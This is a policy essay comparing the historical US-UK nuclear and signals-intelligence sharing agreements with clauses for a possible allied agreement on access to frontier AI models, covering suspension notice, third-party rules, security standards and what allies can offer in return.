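There are only a handful of cases, and in all of them the United States was the main supplier, usually to Britain. Almost any explanation that combines three or four causes will fit so few cases. A fairer test would include more allies that had less to offer than Britain and more countries whose requests the United States turned down at the start.

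The cases also influenced each other. Britain's exclusion from American nuclear sharing in 1946 helped lead it to build its own bomb, partly because ministers would not accept an American monopoly. That bomb later qualified Britain for the 1958 exchange, which ended the exclusion. Lovett consulted Congress in 1947 after the trouble over the Quebec Agreement. UKUSA grew out of the 1943 BRUSA agreement, which the historian Bradley F. Smith, quoted by E-International Relations, calls the "written constitution" of the codebreaking partnership.

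The nuclear and intelligence cases are partly connected. Aldrich describes how American intelligence on the first Soviet atomic test, along with the news about Fuchs, shocked the British chiefs of staff in early 1950 and led to one of their very few discussions of abandoning the independent bomb. If they had abandoned it, Britain could not have met the 1958 condition for American nuclear sharing.

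The signals record is also much thinner than the nuclear one. In 1998, Aldrich called the gap between the two literatures "alarming" and said parts of the intelligence relationship after 1970 were still difficult to study. He warned against broad theories that explain only "pseudo-facts". Historians comparing the two partnerships in 1946 can read the angry telegrams between Attlee and Truman about plutonium plants, but any equally bitter exchange between the signals agencies may still be secret. The signals partnership could therefore look smoother than it was.

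There are hardly any official records for 2026, and neither government has said whether Britain offered anything in return for the October reversal.

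## What carries over to an allied agreement on frontier AI

Officials drafting an agreement on frontier AI could borrow many clauses from the nuclear and signals intelligence agreements, but they would have to adapt most of them because an AI model differs from a bomb design or an intercepted message.

### How AI models differ from the older secrets

The U.S. government owned the bomb designs and intercepts it shared, but frontier models belong to companies. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) see no prospect of public institutions matching the companies' money, staff and knowledge in the foreseeable future. A government that promises an ally access to a frontier model therefore has to persuade or force a company to provide it.

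Zelikow and colleagues think the Defense Production Act, a law on mobilising industry, already lets the president make companies take part in defence work, though they advise against relying on coercion. The Act covers capabilities "essential for the national defense", so a president would have to argue that helping a British tester also helps defend the United States. That argument would be easiest to make for a model that can break into software both countries use.

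A developer can end hosted access in minutes, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights. Zelikow and colleagues make the point about weights for models that a company has published, because it cannot undo the release if a risk is discovered later. The supplier therefore keeps almost all the control if it shares through hosted access, and very little if it hands over weights.

Unlike a hydrogen bomb, a frontier AI model is also a commercial product. A British tester may get early access to a model that anyone in Britain can use a month later. Cutting off an ally costs the developer sales, so the developer has a reason to lobby against it. But news about an unreleased model is valuable to competitors and investors, so the developer also has a reason to limit the number of testers.

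Information about AI also goes out of date much faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single capability index. Models that reached the top of that index have stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. The June 2026 suspension lasted 18 days, more than a third of that time. Britain waited twelve years after 1946 for American weapon designs. At the index's pace, almost ninety models would have held the lead in that time.

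A model more than seven weeks old can still find flaws in a hospital's software, and training methods may stay valuable for longer than any one model. But a delay that would hardly matter in a nuclear agreement could matter a great deal in an AI agreement. If American officials took six weeks to review each new model before British testers could see it, the testers would often be studying a model that was about to lose its lead.

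### One imagined model under four sets of rules

Suppose an American company finishes training a model on 1 March and plans to release it to selected American customers on 1 May. The model is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in common software. The American government starts testing it on 10 March, and a British tester asks for the same access. The table applies four older sets of rules to this request, as if they covered AI.

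| Rules | American test results | Running the model | Training methods | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Yes | Probably | Only if a joint committee approves | From March |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | No | No | No | After Congress passes another law |
| Mutual Defense Agreement, 1958 | Yes, if both governments agree that defence requires them | On the same condition | No | After the US finds the exchange safe, with no deadline |
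| UKUSA default | Yes, including raw records | Only if American agencies hold the model | The US may withhold them if it gives notice | As the American testers produce results |

The British tester would do fairly well under the terms of the Quebec Agreement, which gave scientists a full exchange of information with people in the other country working on the same part of the project. Britain and the United States both test models, so their testers would qualify. Training methods resemble the designs of large plants, which needed case-by-case approval, and Britain builds no frontier models, so it would struggle to show that it needed those methods. Washington would also need British consent before using the model to attack another country's computers, which would give Britain far more power than its testers have now.

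Under the 1946 Act, even the company's own test results would be secret, so British officials might not learn about a flaw until someone used it against them. The June 2026 order was milder because Anthropic could apply for licences.

An AI agreement on the terms of the 1958 nuclear agreement would leave Britain in roughly the position those terms left Canada in 1959. Without a frontier model of its own, Britain could not show "substantial progress", so it would get neither training methods nor weights. It could still get test results, because the 1958 terms cover information needed to assess what an enemy could do. But an unfriendly US administration could delay those results for months without breaking the agreement.

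An agreement modelled on UKUSA would share information fastest, because UKUSA partners pass on material continuously without waiting for a request. If the White House wanted British testers to wait until the Americans had finished, as it did in September 2026, it would need British consent. But the agreement would bind only agencies, so the company that made the model would have no obligation to Britain. If the American testers were using hosted access, they could share their results but not the model. They could also withhold a technique for getting round the model's safeguards, much as they could withhold a codebreaking technique under UKUSA.

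If an agreement on frontier AI copied the commercial clause in UKUSA, the clause would cause a problem that codebreakers rarely faced. British officials could warn a hospital about a software flaw, but they would probably need American consent before telling a security company that planned to sell a fix.

### What existing proposals borrow from history

Zelikow and colleagues propose a small coalition for AI defence, built around the British and American institutes and later expanded. It would study what hostile governments might do with advanced AI, possibly by training dangerous models to learn how to counter them. They note that the Eisenhower administration moved towards sharing more nuclear knowledge with allies, and that the Kennedy administration then pulled back.

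They think extending the coalition to the Five Eyes should not be "an automatic reflex", because that partnership grew out of the needs of signals intelligence. They would draw on its experience of building trust and handling counterintelligence, but choose members by what each could contribute to AI defence. This seems right. The Netherlands and Japan are outside the Five Eyes, but they matter more to the supply of AI chips than New Zealand does. The plan is weaker in its reliance on cooperation between the two institutes. They were testing models together in December 2024, but by September 2026 the White House was asking American companies to make the British wait.

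*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes further and proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with companies. The project would start with a pilot and grow if that worked. Members would join partly to get the advanced chips they need. Because the allies would share in the work, they would depend less on an American promise of access. But the plan assumes that progress will keep requiring enormous amounts of computing power, and Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker otherwise.

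Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the American government to take charge of building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In the chapter *IV. The Project* of Situational Awareness, he points to the Quebec Agreement as a possible model for pooling the work with allies. It is an odd model for an ally to accept, because Britain lost its veto over use of the bomb within five years and its access to plant designs even sooner. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he also borrows from the later nuclear regime, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build weapons.

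Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a similar coalition of democracies that would seek a clear lead in AI. *The Hopium Wars* objects that this strategy means racing China to build machines that neither side can control. The objection applies much more strongly to joint development than to sharing test results, which could help allies notice a dangerous model sooner.

The proposal closest to a treaty is Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. Forethought is a research organisation, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The plan draws on Intelsat, the international consortium set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites, and *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another copy of the proposal, includes draft treaty text. The main terms are these:

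- The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone.
- Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.
- Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other member countries.
- Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down.
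- The founding members would each hold part of the encrypted model weights.

The last two terms would give allies some physical control over the project, which would appeal to Britain but be hard to get through Congress. Members of Congress were uneasy in 1947 when they learned that Britain had a veto over the bomb, and members today might be just as uneasy if a British prime minister could switch off a data centre in Texas. Forethought argues that the United States would gain because the project would entrench its lead.

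Other proposals are less ambitious. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht describes a report he co-wrote on how Washington could promote exports of American AI to allies. Such exports would help allied businesses but would not by themselves give government testers early access. In a 2026 report on AI systems that do AI research, the Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for the risks and on ways to verify what developers are doing. Britain could start that work without a new American law.

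### Clauses and their precedents

**A statutory basis.** The 1958 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act is the best precedent for Congress consenting in advance to sharing with allies. Congress could let named allied institutes use unreleased American models without an export licence, once the president had found that sharing with them was safe. That would stop the Commerce Department from cutting them off with a letter like the one in June. The statute should leave out the "substantial progress" test, because very few allies have frontier developers and the rest would fail it.

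Congress would also have to decide how such a law would fit with an executive order of early June 2026. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the order lets the U.S. government preview certain models before any other "trusted partner". The previews are voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models are covered, so an ally cannot tell whether a U.S. review is delaying its access to a model. RUSI contrasts this with EU law, in which the AI Office's powers to request information and evaluate models are public.

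UKUSA's main rule, exchange by default, would work well for test results and incident reports. Each government would share them unless the other agreed to an exclusion. Techniques for defeating a model's safeguards could follow UKUSA's looser rule, which let either side withhold a method if it gave notice. Training methods and weights should probably stay outside the exchange unless the governments agree otherwise, since companies would strongly resist sharing them.

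The drafters should avoid anything like the 1950 exception for newly developed fields. Exclusions could also expire after, say, four weeks unless the government that requested them asks again. UKUSA had no such limit, but an open-ended exclusion harms an ally much more when a model may stay ahead of its rivals for only seven weeks.

**A third-party rule.** The 1961 agreement on classified information is the clearest precedent, and governments still agree to similar terms. Under the UK's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine, a 2026 partnership on military AI, the two countries will extend the results to trusted allies "by mutual agreement".

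For AI, the rule needs exceptions written in advance. If British testers use an American model to find a flaw in a German company's software, the company needs to be told quickly so it can fix it. The agreement could let testers warn the maker of the affected software without asking Washington each time. It could also let them report to their own country's oversight bodies, as Privacy International has recommended for intelligence agreements.

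**Security standards.** UKUSA required common minimum standards, and the 1958 agreement barred either country from lowering its protection. An AI agreement would need standards for developers as well as governments. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security for AI companies. The third would probably stop criminal groups and insiders, but protection against the most capable governments requires the higher levels. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third level. An ally could reasonably refuse to meet a standard for protecting model weights that the American developer did not meet itself.

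The security standard should depend on what the countries share. A summary of test results needs much less protection than a copy of a model's weights, and demanding the highest level for everything would exclude allies that only want the summary.

**Seconded staff.** The main precedents are the British scientists at Los Alamos and the liaison officers at the NSA and GCHQ. Allied evaluators could work inside the American testing centre, and Americans inside UK AISI. The agreement should say that secondees may use the models they need for the job regardless of nationality, because the June order barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Zelikow and colleagues warn that American arms export rules are "bound to obstruct" multinational work of this kind. An AI agreement would also need to say how each country vets its staff. The Quebec Agreement did not, and Klaus Fuchs, one of the British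 scientists at Los Alamos, passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

**Notice before suspension.** The 1958 agreement requires a year's notice to end the exchange of information, while UKUSA set no minimum. The lead on Epoch's index would change about seven times in a year, so a president with a real security concern would never accept having to wait that long.

Thirty days might be a workable compromise for government testers and essential services. Washington could still suspend access immediately if it found a specific dangerous flaw, but would have to describe the flaw to the ally within a few days. UKUSA's rule on withheld techniques is a partial precedent, because notices of withheld techniques had to convey why the information mattered. The clause need not protect public access, which is much harder to supervise.

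**Minimum services during disputes**

Partners often kept some services going during political disputes, as in 1973 and 2025, although the older agreements did not list any that had to continue. The 2024 amendment to the Mutual Defense Agreement is slightly similar in that it keeps the duty to protect secrets in force after the agreement ends.

Under an AI agreement, each side could promise to always warn the other about serious flaws in essential services and about models escaping their controls. The agreement could also let testers keep their access to models they were already examining. I expect Washington would resist this clause least, because an American hospital also benefits when British testers report a flaw in software that both countries use.

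### What allies can offer in return

UK AISI's test results are the most obvious British contribution. The British government is also learning how to use the models for defence. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that two government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit. These findings would help Washington most where the two governments run the same software. But AISI's test results may lose some of their bargaining value if American testers catch up, as the British uranium of 1948 did once the Americans had enough.

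Skilled people are harder to replace. Zelikow and colleagues point out that the best AI researchers come from many countries, and that enough of them must believe their work makes more than one country safer. A government cannot trade its citizens as it once traded uranium, though. It can fund training, second its own experts and make it easier for them to get security clearance, but a British researcher at an American company will not resign over a dispute between the two governments.

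Chip-making equipment gives allies much more leverage. Outside China, the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the supply of AI hardware. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods that governments control have six to 59 manufacturers each. The best-known example is the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the circuits on advanced chips. The Americans will need to keep buying such equipment, unlike a stock of uranium.

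The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that allies pool these strengths and use them to bargain for frontier access. Britain would need such an arrangement because it does not control ASML and could not make the threat alone. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* goes further, arguing that if Washington refuses access and China offers it, allies should be willing to stop sending chips to the United States and turn to China.

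That threat would be dangerous for most American allies to carry out, because they also rely on the United States for defence, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American export rules reach some chip equipment made abroad with American technology. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, offers Europe a gentler argument. Limits on ASML's sales to China reduce the money available for research that also benefits American AI hardware. A European government could therefore ask for secure model access as one condition of continuing to enforce those limits.

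Allies have much less computing capacity than the United States, but they can offer sites with the land and electricity that developers need. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), while the EU has about 5%. Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale* reports that American companies promised to invest $200 billion in Britain's AI sector under the Tech Prosperity Deal.

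A data centre depends less on its location than the signals stations in Cyprus and Hong Kong did, so a company can move the work elsewhere if it has spare capacity. Hosting one may still help a country over time. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a useful place in the American supply chain would create "some minimal mutual dependency".

Intelligence may be the ally's most distinctive contribution. Developers can see how people use their models but know much less about what hostile governments are planning. Allied agencies can also supply data that no company can collect. Ukraine, for example, has no frontier model to trade, but it has recent experience of war. In August 2026, Britain gained access to insights from Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that draws on frontline experience, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop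 battle-winning technology* (2026).

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) advises countries to concentrate on one or two specialist strengths and trade them for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. It suggests negotiating directly with companies and giving governments the power to block foreign purchases of strategically important AI businesses. Negotiating with companies would not have helped in June, because no contract with Anthropic could have overridden the Commerce Department. An ally would need commitments from both the company and the US government.

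### Would more sharing mean more leaks?

Every additional partner increases the risk of a leak. If each partner had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and the chances were independent, the risk of at least one such leak would be about 10% with five partners and 18% with ten. The 2% is invented to illustrate how quickly small risks add up. The calculation also ignores differences in severity. Losing a test report would be embarrassing, whereas losing the weights could give a hostile government the whole model.

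This is a strong reason not to give allies model weights, but a much weaker objection to hosted access, which keeps the model on its developer's computers. A tester could still leak a technique for defeating the model's safeguards. Secrecy is also likely to protect a capability only for a limited time. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that the cost of reproducing a new AI capability tends to fall after it is first demonstrated, as hardware and methods improve. A leak could still give a hostile government the capability months early, but excluding an ally to prevent that leak would deprive the ally of those months to prepare.

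### Does Washington gain by keeping its discretion?

An American official could reasonably prefer to decide case by case what to share. Nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, and a binding promise might force the United States to share something it had not imagined when it signed. Discretion also gives it bargaining power, because a government that can withdraw access at any time can ask for something in return for maintaining it. Axios describes frontier models, chips and infrastructure as new instruments of American influence.

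However, the threat becomes less useful as allies prepare for it. RUSI reports that British companies including BAE Systems and Babcock have announced plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of Chinese models. Some of this would have happened anyway, and much of it may fail. Still, each ally that switches to another supplier leaves Washington with less influence and American companies with fewer customers.

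Washington could also keep most of the discretion it needs under a binding agreement. The 1958 agreement, which has lasted nearly seventy years, lets either government refuse a transfer it judges too risky. The emergency exception described above would serve the same purpose. Washington would mainly give up the ability to suspend access without warning or explanation, and doing that to a close ally is hard to defend as a security measure.

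### Would a binding agreement deepen dependence?

The June order gave allies good reason to worry about relying on American AI. Giambertoni calls European doubts about dependence on the United States "a legitimate response to accumulated asymmetry". An agreement could make the problem worse by making reliance feel safe. Hospitals and ministries would build their work around American models, and governments would find it harder to justify paying for weaker ones at home. Britain's hydrogen bomb designers faced a similar problem after 1958.

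But most allies are already dependent. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* argues that countries without their own frontier models or enough computing power must choose between dependence and weakness. An ally that turns down an agreement would probably still use American models, but without a promise of notice or a guaranteed minimum. Signing would harm an ally mainly if it led the ally to abandon its alternatives.

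An ally can limit that harm by paying for a fallback. It could keep a less capable model running on its own computers for essential services and test each year whether a hospital or power company could manage with it. It could also build skills with other countries in the same position. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, for example, proposes that Britain and Canada work together to bring AI into their economies and armed forces. UK AISI helps keep Britain a valuable partner, as Britain's weapons laboratory does in the nuclear exchange, so cutting the institute's budget after securing an agreement would be a mistake.
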